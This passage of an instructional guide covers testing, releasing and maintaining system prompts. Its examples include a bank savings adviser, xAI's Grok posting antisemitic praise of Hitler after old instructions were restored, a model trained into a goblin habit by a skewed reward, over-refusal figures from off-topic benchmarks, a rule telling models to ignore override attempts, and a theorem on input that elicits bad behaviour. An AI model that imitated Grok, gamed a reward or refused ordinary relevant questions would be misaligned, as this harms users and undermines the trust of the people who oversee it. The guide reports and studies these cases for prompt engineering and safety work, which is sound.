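The developer can measure how similar the stories are with the pairwise agreement score from her consistency tests, but now she wants a low score. Suppose she starts the whaling story 50 times and labels the first crisis in each. If 30 stories open with a storm, 10 with an injury and 10 with the sighting of a whale, then 525 of the 1,225 possible pairs (43%) share an opening. If a program instead picks one of 20 openings at random and puts it in the input, only about 5% of pairs should match. She then needs to label the stories again at turn 20. If 40% of pairs have the same plot by that point, the random openings have done little to vary the rest of the story.

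## Releasing a prompt and keeping it working

Suppose version 8 of the adviser's prompt has beaten version 7 on the held-out set. No customer has used it yet. To release it, the bank's developer takes five steps:

1. She records the exact text of the prompt, along with the model, the settings and the test results.
2. She runs all her tests on the finished product, with its memory and other software switched on.
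3. She gives version 8 to a small share of customers.
4. She checks a sample of real conversations under both versions.
5. She keeps version 7 ready, so that she can switch back within minutes.

OpenAI's *Prompting* similarly recommends that developers keep prompts in their own code, have colleagues review each change and run the tests every time they publish. Developers can compare versions, or return to an earlier one, by using feature flags, which turn a change on for some users and off for others. OpenAI used to store prompts for developers too, but it scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026.

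The record should include the model's full name. Companies often offer both a general name, which they can switch to a newer model without notice, and a dated name for one fixed version. OpenAI strongly recommends the dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, because even versions from the same family can give different results with the same prompt.

### A gradual release

Suppose the adviser has 10,000 conversations a day and, with version 7 of the prompt, leaves out the question about debts in 2% of them. Version 8 has a fault that the tests missed, which raises the rate to 4%. The fault causes 200 extra failures a day if every customer gets version 8, but only ten if 5% of customers get it.

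Those 500 conversations a day are enough to reveal a fault of this size. The developer might decide in advance to withdraw version 8 if a judge model finds 20 or more failures in a day. A version as good as the old one would reach that number by chance on about one day in 300, while the faulty version would reach it on about half the days. Rare faults take much longer to appear. If version 8 recommends a particular share in one conversation in 10,000, the developer has only a 30% chance of seeing that in the first week.

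She should assign versions by customer rather than by conversation, because a returning customer may otherwise get different advice from a different prompt. She should also run both versions on the same days. If she compares this week's version 8 with last week's version 7, she may mistake a change in customers' questions for a change in the adviser.

Complaints usefully supplement the sample, but customers who never learn that the adviser should have asked about debts have no reason to complain. Reading ordinary conversations also turns up new test cases. OpenAI's guidance for developers gives an example that starts with a review of an apartment-leasing assistant's real conversations to find failures of the prompt.

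Switching back to version 7 doesn't remove what the model already wrote under version 8. Conversations in progress still contain those replies, and customers' stored memory may contain notes written under version 8. If the fault affected those notes, the developer has to find and correct them separately.

### The Claude Code length limits

In April 2026 Anthropic released a system prompt line that had passed weeks of tests, and withdrew it four days later. The line was for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which writes text between tool calls such as reading a file or running a program. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the new model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses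 to 100, "unless the task requires more detail".

Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. It was already investigating complaints about Claude Code, and as part of that work it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

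The original tests were too narrow. Anthropic mentions only one test that showed the drop, even in the broader set, so the line probably did no measurable harm on many kinds of task. A small test set can also miss a 3% drop by chance. And Anthropic blames the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so a test of the line in a slightly different prompt might not have shown a drop.

The line limits what the model writes between tool calls, and that text becomes part of the input for its next step. The limit can therefore affect the programming as well as the commentary, which is easy to overlook because the line looks like a rule about style. Anthropic doesn't say that this is how the damage occurred.

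Anthropic couldn't identify the line from users' complaints either. The complaints had begun in early March, because Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, a change it reversed on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug also kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests and staff didn't reproduce the problems. Some staff were using a different build from the public one.

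A single user would hardly notice a drop of this size. If the success rate falls from 80% to 77%, someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day will see an average of 2.3 failures a day instead of 2. The line was also live for only the last four days of the period, so it can't have caused most of the complaints.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has told its developers to apply a line written for one model only to that model, because one such line had also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Changes that might make the agent less capable will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use the public build.

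Anthropic didn't promise to announce prompt changes, one of the criticisms that InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* collected from online discussions. The complaint is fair because a company that builds its own product on Claude Code has to rerun its tests after a prompt change and can't do that without knowing about it.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

The savings adviser's developer knows when she has changed her prompt, but a company can also change one by accident, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, and on 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought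 back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI removed lines from the prompt, tested the results, and identified three lines that were responsible. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in threads that contained hate speech, when it should have refused. xAI removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt.

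This is xAI's own account. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that, in the same days, xAI had also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That instruction isn't among the three that xAI blamed, and outsiders can't easily check how much it contributed.

The line about tone is harmless when a post is about football, so testing it only on ordinary posts would not reveal the problem. The developer of the whaling story would face the same risk if she added "Match the player's tone" to her prompt. She would need test players who write abuse as well as ones who write like Melville.

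A review of Grok's prompt file might not have caught the mistake, because other code added the lines. To guard against this, a developer can have her software store the complete text it sends to the model and alert her if the system prompt differs from the released version.

### A new model under the same prompt

The same prompt can also produce different output after the model is updated. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts for classifying online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic on five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. When they moved from an older model to a newer one, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update.

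One of these updates happened automatically for anyone who used the model's general name. On one set of comments, it cut the accuracy of a plain instruction from 76.7% to 67.1%, but raised the accuracy of the same instruction with two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. A developer who had compared the two before the update and chosen the plain one would then have had the less accurate prompt.

Those models are long obsolete, but the pattern has persisted. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to successive models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question 50 times to separate real changes from random variation in sampling. Some upgrades raised the score on a set of questions by up to 7.3 points, but even then the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions.

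A newer model can also make a different kind of mistake. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 OpenAI models the same prompt and 45 real descriptions of symptoms, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and staying at home. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 74% and didn't improve steadily with newer releases. Three of the models show how the errors changed:

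| Model | Correct answers | Errors that recommended too much care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 203 of 450 (45%) | 247 of 247 |
| o4-mini-high | 310 of 450 (69%) | 96 of 140 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 233 of 450 (52%) | 216 of 217 |

When staying at home was the right answer, o4-mini-high gave that answer about half the time and GPT-5.2 almost never did. A health company that had switched from o4-mini-high to GPT-5.2 would have begun sending nearly everyone to a doctor. This may be safer for some patients, but only two of the study's 45 cases were emergencies, which is too few to tell. The study also doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 is worse at the task, since a prompt revised for that model might have corrected many of these errors.

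The models also differed in how much their answers varied between runs. o4-mini-high answered 20 of the 45 cases correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, while GPT-4.5 was either right in every run of a case or wrong in every run. So the results of a consistency test apply only to the model the developer tested.

### Changing models in mid-conversation

If the games company changes the narrator's model, some players will be on turn 30, and the new model will have to continue a story that another model wrote. Products also switch models when one is overloaded, or to save money on easy messages.

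Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of switching models during a conversation, using nine models. One model wrote every reply except the last, and another wrote the last. The researchers compared that last reply with the one the second model gave when it had written all the earlier replies itself. They used 200 conversations from each of two tests, one in which users added instructions over three turns and one with ten questions about a passage.

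In the test of instructions, switching models partway through a conversation changed the share of conversations that met every requirement by between −8 and +13 percentage points. GPT-5 nano did 13 points better when it took over from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because it continued a format that already followed the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse when it took over from GPT-5 nano. Of the 72 possible switches between different models, 18 had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance.

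The effects were smaller for questions about a passage, at most about 4 points in either direction. The passage was still in the input, so the second model could have checked every earlier answer against it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes stayed consistent with the first model's answers instead.

These conversations were short and had only one reply after the switch, so they don't show what happens over the next twenty turns of a story. The narrator's developer can test this by cutting stored stories at random turns and having the new model continue them. She then compares the results with the old model's continuations and with stories the new model wrote from the start. If the switch causes problems, she can let players finish their current stories on the old model. Khraishi and colleagues also recommend recording which model wrote each turn and paying special attention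 to the first turns after a switch. Without that record, a developer who finds Pruitt talking on turn 31 may reword a prompt that didn't cause the problem.

### When the old model is withdrawn

A dated model name protects a product from silent updates only until the company withdraws that version. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the 13 November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, while a preview model may get only two weeks.

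Many developers don't act on the notice they get before a model is withdrawn. Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a withdrawn model, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Not all of these products had broken, since some were no longer in use and some developers were only tidying up. But in about 8% of the replacements, the product had been failing silently. One application that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its code hid the error message. Only 4.5% of developers' notes on the changes mentioned a set of tests, although some developers may have tested without saying so.

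*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful model replacement at the software company Verint. Its product answered questions for customer-service staff in 5.3 million chats a month using Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be withdrawn. The team first rejected models that couldn't keep to the required output format. It then compared the rest with the old model on accuracy, speed and how often they answered "I don't know". Finally, it checked for stock phrases such as "according to the information provided".

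Two OpenAI models failed the format check. Qwen3-32B had trouble with it too, until Verint's team added examples of correct output to the prompt. With that small change, it became the main replacement and was more accurate than the old model. The team also tried rewriting the prompt for another of the new models, by hand and with optimizers, but no version was clearly better than the original. A model change therefore doesn't always require a new prompt. Verint learned this only by testing the old prompt, and its test sets were small enough to miss modest differences.

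### What to test again

The tests that a developer has to rerun depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| A line of the prompt | All test cases, on every model that will receive the line |
| The product's model | Everything, including long conversations, repeated runs and the removal of single lines |
| The judge model | The replies that people have already graded |
| Temperature or amount of reasoning | All test cases, with repeated runs |
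| Memory, or how the software shortens a conversation | Cases with stored notes, and conversations long enough to be cut |

A product may also handle each message in several model calls with separate prompts, for example to check that the message is safe, sort it by topic and then answer it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, recommends retesting all of these prompts when the model changes and treating the change as a full release.

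The judge is easy to forget because customers never see its output. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the prompts of two model judges fixed while changing the models. They compared the judges' grades of how relevant a text was to a search with human grades. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, one judge's accuracy on one collection of texts fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. The other judge, which worked through a list of questions, improved from 39.0% to 45.1%. Smaller updates mostly did less damage. If the bank's developer updates the adviser and the judge on the same day, she can't tell which one caused a change in the pass rate. She should update the judge first and have it grade replies she has already graded.

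When the model changes, it matters to test removing each line again, because some lines exist only to correct a tendency of the old model. On the new model, such a line may do nothing or cause a new fault. A line previously deleted as useless may also turn out to be necessary.

Her old results don't carry over to a new model because they depended on both the prompt and the model. The 300 cases without a failure, which supported a failure rate of at most 1%, were replies from one model, and a new model computes different probabilities from the same text. The new model may well be better, but the old replies can't show that. A quick check of 40 cases with no failures would only support a failure rate of at most 7.2%, so the bank would have to stop claiming "at most 1%" until she had run more cases.

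She can send the same 300 held-out messages to the new model and grade the new replies, as long as she hasn't used the messages to revise the prompt or to choose between models, and they still resemble what customers ask.

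## What a system prompt cannot control, and what can be used instead

Some lines in a system prompt exist only to correct a habit the model picked up in training. OpenAI added such a line to Codex, its programming agent, because the new model GPT-5.5 kept putting goblins into its metaphors.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose again with GPT-5.4, when most mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for playful language and described the world as complex and strange. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

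The Nerdy prompt was only part of the cause. In training, OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Later training probably strengthened the habit, because it reused text the models had written. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the reward, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

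OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The line in Codex's system prompt was a stopgap until a later model could be trained without this tendency.

Adding the line was a sensible stopgap, since it is far easier than retraining the model, although OpenAI doesn't say how well it worked. The line also covered only Codex. If the whaling story ran on GPT-5.5, its developer would need a line of her own, worded carefully because a ban on creatures would also remove the whales. She could not fix the cause, since she doesn't train the model, and she would find nothing in her own prompt to explain the goblins.

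### When the user and the developer disagree

The user's message is part of the same input as the system prompt, so the two can conflict. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured which one models follow when they can't follow both. In one test, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. The researchers built 1,200 conflicts of this kind, all simple enough for a program to check. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it, but in a conflict they followed the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

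Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of the conflicts. GPT 5.4 followed it in 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1%, and the open model Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. The two studies used different conflicts, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress exactly. The leading companies have also released stronger models since.

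Not every one of these failures is clearly a fault. A developer who writes "use at least ten sentences" may mean it as a default that users can change, and the wording doesn't make this clear. This ambiguity may be one reason firmer wording helps so much. McCauley and colleagues compared several versions of the same 99 tests. The models followed the system prompt's rule 78.3% of the time when the prompt simply stated it, and 93.2% of the time when the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. For Qwen 3 235B, the rate rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

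A third version also told the model how to refuse, and the average score fell back to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1's score dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. A reply now had to follow the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so the models didn't necessarily break the original rule more often. But the lower scores are a reason not to rely on a model for exact wording. If the bank's lawyers require a particular sentence, ordinary software can print it.

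Some models give the system prompt little priority over the user's instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system prompt and user instructions about format, vocabulary and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. A developer choosing a model can test this in an afternoon with 20 or 30 conflicts from her own product.

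Most customers never ask the savings adviser to break a rule, so a conflict test overstates its everyday failure rate. Suppose 200 of the adviser's 10,000 daily conversations include a request for a share tip. The models McCauley and colleagues tested followed restrictions on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time on average. At that rate, about 12 customers a day would get a tip. At GPT 5.4's rate of 97.9%, about four would.

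### Questions outside the product's purpose

A user can also ask for something harmless that the product isn't meant to provide. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, set up 21 assistants with narrow purposes, such as helping bank customers or booking medical appointments. Each had a system prompt that listed what it should answer and what it should refuse. The researchers asked 50 relevant questions per assistant and 3,351 irrelevant ones, taken from exams in many subjects. They also disguised the irrelevant questions as relevant ones. These are the results in English for the commercial models:

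| Model | Relevant questions answered | Plain irrelevant questions refused | Disguised irrelevant questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

All six models are at least a year old, and the three strongest already refused nearly every plain question. The first column matters as much as the others. GPT-4o mini refused most irrelevant questions but also a third of the relevant ones, which would be the worse fault for a bank.

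Lei and colleagues argue that a model which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this is a warning about more serious rules. That seems too strong for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered almost all the plain questions but refused most of the disguised ones. It may have answered the plain ones because it classified helping with a fraction as harmless. The bank's developer should decide whether she minds her adviser doing a customer's homework before she revises the prompt twenty times to prevent it.

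Once a model has answered a question it should have refused, it can become more likely to answer others. Researchers tested this with five open models by letting an assistant meant for staff questions answer one irrelevant question, then asking another. Llama 3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain irrelevant questions before the lapse and 53.0% after it. Two of the five models hardly changed on plain questions, but all five refused far fewer disguised ones. The model's earlier reply is part of the input for its next one.

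A reminder to follow the system prompt, placed after the user's message, helped some models greatly but made another worse. Lei and colleagues score each model by combining its rates for answering relevant questions and refusing irrelevant ones, so that a model has to do well on both. The reminder raised this score from 53.9 to 95.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and by 2.9 points for GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 8.5 points, because it began to refuse relevant questions too and answered only 56.6% of them.

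### A theorem about system prompts

Better models and firmer wording reduce these failures, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, no system prompt can eliminate them.

They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₊ is a well-behaved source, P₋ is a badly behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model has any input. The input is evidence about which source is writing. Suppose α is one in a billion, and P₋ is 1,000 times as likely as P₊ to produce a certain sentence. One such sentence in the input raises the odds of the bad source to about one in a million. Three make the odds even, and four make them 1,000 to one in favour of the bad source.

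In general, if each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β on average, the following number of sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to the bad source's. With α at one in a billion, a factor of 1,000 per sentence (β = 6.9) and ε = 0.1, the required length is about three and a half sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only one more sentence.

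A system prompt is evidence for the good source, so it raises the number of sentences needed to elicit bad behaviour, roughly in proportion to its own length. Wolf and colleagues estimated the ratio at 1.5 for one behaviour of Llama 2, so the adviser's six-sentence prompt would add about nine sentences, plus some smaller terms. Enough sentences can still overcome it. Generating 100 replies and picking the best helps even less, adding less than one sentence to the required length.

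This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The bad source must behave badly after every possible input, each sentence must keep providing evidence for one source over the other, and the model must weigh all this evidence as the mixture implies. A model that could disregard part of its input, or recover after a lapse, need not satisfy these assumptions. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model to check. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. The original model shifted towards it after about three sentences.

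Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem has little bearing on ordinary use. It proves that a certain input exists, but not that a customer with £5,000 to save will ever type it. A bank that claims "at most 2% of conversations" can still be right. The theorem undermines a claim of "never", but the bank already couldn't guarantee that, because softmax gives every token some probability. The theorem also doesn't cover software that withholds replies. If all 100 candidate replies are bad, choosing the best one still produces a bad reply, but a program that can reject all of them doesn't have to show any.

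### Fixed formats

Software can also act before the model has finished writing. Suppose the adviser has to fill in a form instead of writing freely:

- Debts: none, credit card, other or unknown
- Next step: ask about debts, clear the card, build up savings or pass to staff
- Explanation: free text

When the model reaches "Next step", the software sets the probability of every token that doesn't fit one of the four options to zero. If the model gives "clear" a probability of 0.50, "build" 0.20, "ask" 0.10 and "pass" 0.05, the remaining 0.15 is spread over other tokens. The software removes that 0.15 and rescales the four options to 0.59, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06. The adviser can no longer enter "buy Bitcoin" as a next step, whatever the customer types.

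This is a guarantee that no prompt wording can give. It would have prevented most of the unreadable labels in the tutoring experiment. The software still has to check that the form is complete, because a reply can hit its length limit halfway through.

But the guarantee covers only the answer's format, so the answer can still be false. The model can enter "none" under debts for a customer who has just mentioned a credit card, and the form will look correct. A restriction can also hide a problem. The 0.15 probability that the software discarded may have belonged to the start of "I'm not sure", so the form needs an option like "pass to staff".

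The explanation is still free text, so it can mention Bitcoin. If the bank wants certainty that the adviser never recommends a particular share, it can drop the explanation field and write one standard explanation for each next step. The customer will then get correct but rather stiff replies.

### Rules in ordinary code

Once the facts are on a form, the model doesn't have to choose the next step at all. A few lines of code can do it:

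```
if debts are unknown: ask about debts
else if there is credit card debt: clear the card first
else if savings are under three months' spending: build up savings
else: pass to staff
```

This code always gives the same advice to customers with the same facts on the form, which the fifth line of the adviser's prompt could not ensure.

The main risk is now that the model fills in the form incorrectly. If it reads each of three facts correctly 99% of the time, independently, it gets all three right for 97% of customers. For two customers in the same position, both forms will be right 94% of the time. The adviser can reduce these errors by showing customers what it has recorded and asking whether it is correct. A similar question settled changed answers in the experiment on financial risk. The bank can also look up the balance on its own credit cards, but not on cards from other lenders.

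Some prompt instructions are needed only because the software gives the model an option it shouldn't have. McCauley and colleagues tested system prompts that forbade the model to use any of its tools, such as a search function, while users tried to get it to use one. On average the models obeyed only 53.2% of the time, by far their worst result on tool restrictions. A developer who wants no tool calls can prevent them by not giving the model any tools.

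Code fails in situations nobody foresaw. If a customer writes "my dad died and left me £5,000 and his overdraft", her message doesn't fit the form and the four rules don't cover it. A model with a system prompt can at least respond sensibly.

### A second model and human reviewers

For free text, the developer can have a second model check each reply before the customer sees it. Suppose 1% of the adviser's replies recommend a particular investment, and the checker catches 90% of these but also stops 2% of good replies. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 break the rule. The checker stops 90 of them and lets ten through. It also stops 198 good replies, so more than two thirds of the replies it stops are good.

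Unlike a fixed format, a checker gives no absolute guarantee, but the developer can measure how often it misses faulty replies. If it catches all of 300 faulty replies, she can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%. Combined with a 1% limit on the adviser's own failures, this would mean that at most one bad reply in 10,000 gets through, though with only 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong. To show the same thing by testing the finished product, she would need roughly 23,000 cases without a failure.

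The 300 faulty replies are hard to find because they have to be typical of the adviser's real failures, and an adviser that fails 1% of the time produces 300 failures in about 30,000 conversations. She can write faulty replies herself, but then the limit covers only faults like the ones she thought of, and real ones may be harder to spot. The checker also adds a delay. The software can't take back words already on the customer's screen, so it has to hold the whole reply until the check is done.

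Staff are better used to review the 288 replies that the checker stopped than to replace the checker and read all 10,000. At a minute per reply, reviewing the 288 takes less than five hours a day, while reading all of them would take 167. Staff can also deal with the customer whose father died.

Human judgement isn't necessarily a better standard, though. In *Aegix Pulse*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) had model judges and people rate social media posts for qualities such as consistency with a brand. The human reviewers agreed little with one another, and their ratings didn't consistently confirm the improvements that the model judges had found. Both people and models find it far easier to judge whether a reply names a share than whether it sounds like the brand.

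### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. It takes up no space in the input, and it can work well on faults that can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of fault, including deception and flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults and still worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

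These were well-known faults with public tests. When the test is narrow, training can improve the score without improving much else. When Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its tests, the model did better on that test but no better in separate audits. Anthropic calls this risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect. Tuning a prompt on 40 cases carries the same risk, though training costs more. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of admirable AIs carried over better to new situations.

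Even a company with full control of training can't choose how far the effects of its training examples spread. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI had the opposite problem with the goblins, when it rewarded a style in one context and the habit spread to all the others.

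Fine-tuning would make sense for the bank if it had thousands of good replies from its own staff and wanted the model to write in a manner that is hard to describe. Fine-tuning would be a poor way to enforce the 150-word limit, which code can check exactly. If the bank decided to advise customers to save four months' spending instead of three, it could change a prompt in minutes, but it would have to prepare new examples to retrain a fine-tuned model.

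### Steering inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Steering means changing these numbers while the model runs to push its output in a particular direction. This requires access to the model's internals, so developers can steer open models but usually not models they use through OpenAI's or Anthropic's API.

Its attraction is that it can come in degrees. *DIAL* (2026) starts from two sets of probabilities for the next token, one computed with an instruction in the input and one without. It combines them at a chosen level, a:

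new probability ∝ (probability without)^(1 − a) × (probability with)^a

If the instruction is "Write like Shakespeare" and the next word is either "thou" or "you", "thou" might have a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.4 with it. At level 1 the probability is 0.4, the same as with prompting. At level 0.5 it falls to 0.21, and at level 2 it rises to 0.80. Computing both sets of probabilities doubles the work, so the researchers trained a small add-on that edits the activations to get nearly the same effect in one pass, with the model keeping 96% to 99% of its normal speed.

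The dial works for personas such as "Be humorous". On the small open model Gemma 2 9B, the average persona score was 12.0 out of 100 with no instruction, 76.4 at level 1 and 91.4 at level 2. The whaling story's developer might want to hold her narrator's period voice at 60%. Prompting can't do that reliably, though it scored 92.5 at full strength.

Steering does much worse on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. This table shows the share of 541 requests in which the model followed every instruction:

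| Model | Prompting | Steering alone, at its best level | Prompting and steering at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 50.5% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 47.5% | 75.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| LFM 2.5 1.2B | 83.4% | 57.1% | 85.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 53.4% | 42.3% | 65.1% |

Prompting beat steering on all six models, by 11 to 26 points, and combining the two beat prompting alone on five of them. Stronger steering isn't always better. With a prompt, Llama's score fell to 71.2% at steering level 2, below its score with prompting alone, and high levels can make the text less coherent.

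Other tests of steering had similar results. Lei and colleagues tried a simpler form of it on two of their 21 assistants. With Phi-4, steering raised the combined score by 2.6 and 3.8 points for those two, while their reminder after the user's message raised it by 14.9 points across all 21. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports a larger effect with Llama 3.1 8B, which usually follows the user over the system prompt when the two conflict. Steering raised the share of cases in which it followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The test covered only four conflicts, and the steered model still failed to do so nearly half the time.

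### Where each requirement belongs

The bank's developer can now move some of the adviser's requirements out of the system prompt:

| Requirement | Where to put it | What this guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | System prompt | Nothing absolute | An occasional stiff or technical reply |
| At most 150 words | System prompt, with a word count in code and a short standard reply as a fallback | No reply over the limit | The fallback is less helpful |
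| Debts before recommendations | Form and code | No recommendation while debts are marked "unknown" | The model misreads what the customer wrote |
| Card debt first | Code | The right order for the facts on the form | The facts are wrong |
| No particular shares, funds or cryptocurrencies | Fixed list of next steps, with the bank's own explanations | No such recommendation | The bank's own text contains a mistake |
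| The same, if the model writes the explanations | System prompt and a checker | A measured upper limit on failures | Both miss the same reply |
| Same advice for the same position | Code | Identical advice for identical forms | Two customers describe the same position differently |

The system prompt is still useful for telling the model how to interpret "got 5k spare, 2k on the card", how to ask about debts tactfully, and when to call a colleague. None of the other methods can handle unforeseen messages with so little effort. If the adviser already meets a requirement often enough with the prompt alone, and a failure would do little harm, building a form to enforce it is wasted effort.

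The narrator's rules are harder to move out of the system prompt because the narrator writes prose. A story record can show that a character is dead, but the model still has to write the scene. To keep Pruitt silent, the developer could have the model put all speech in a separate list, with each line assigned to a speaker from a fixed set of names that excludes Pruitt. She could also block quotation marks everywhere else. Pruitt would then never have a line of dialogue, but the narrator could still write "Pruitt tells you that the mate is lying". To prevent that, she needs the instruction in the system prompt and a judge model to check for failures.
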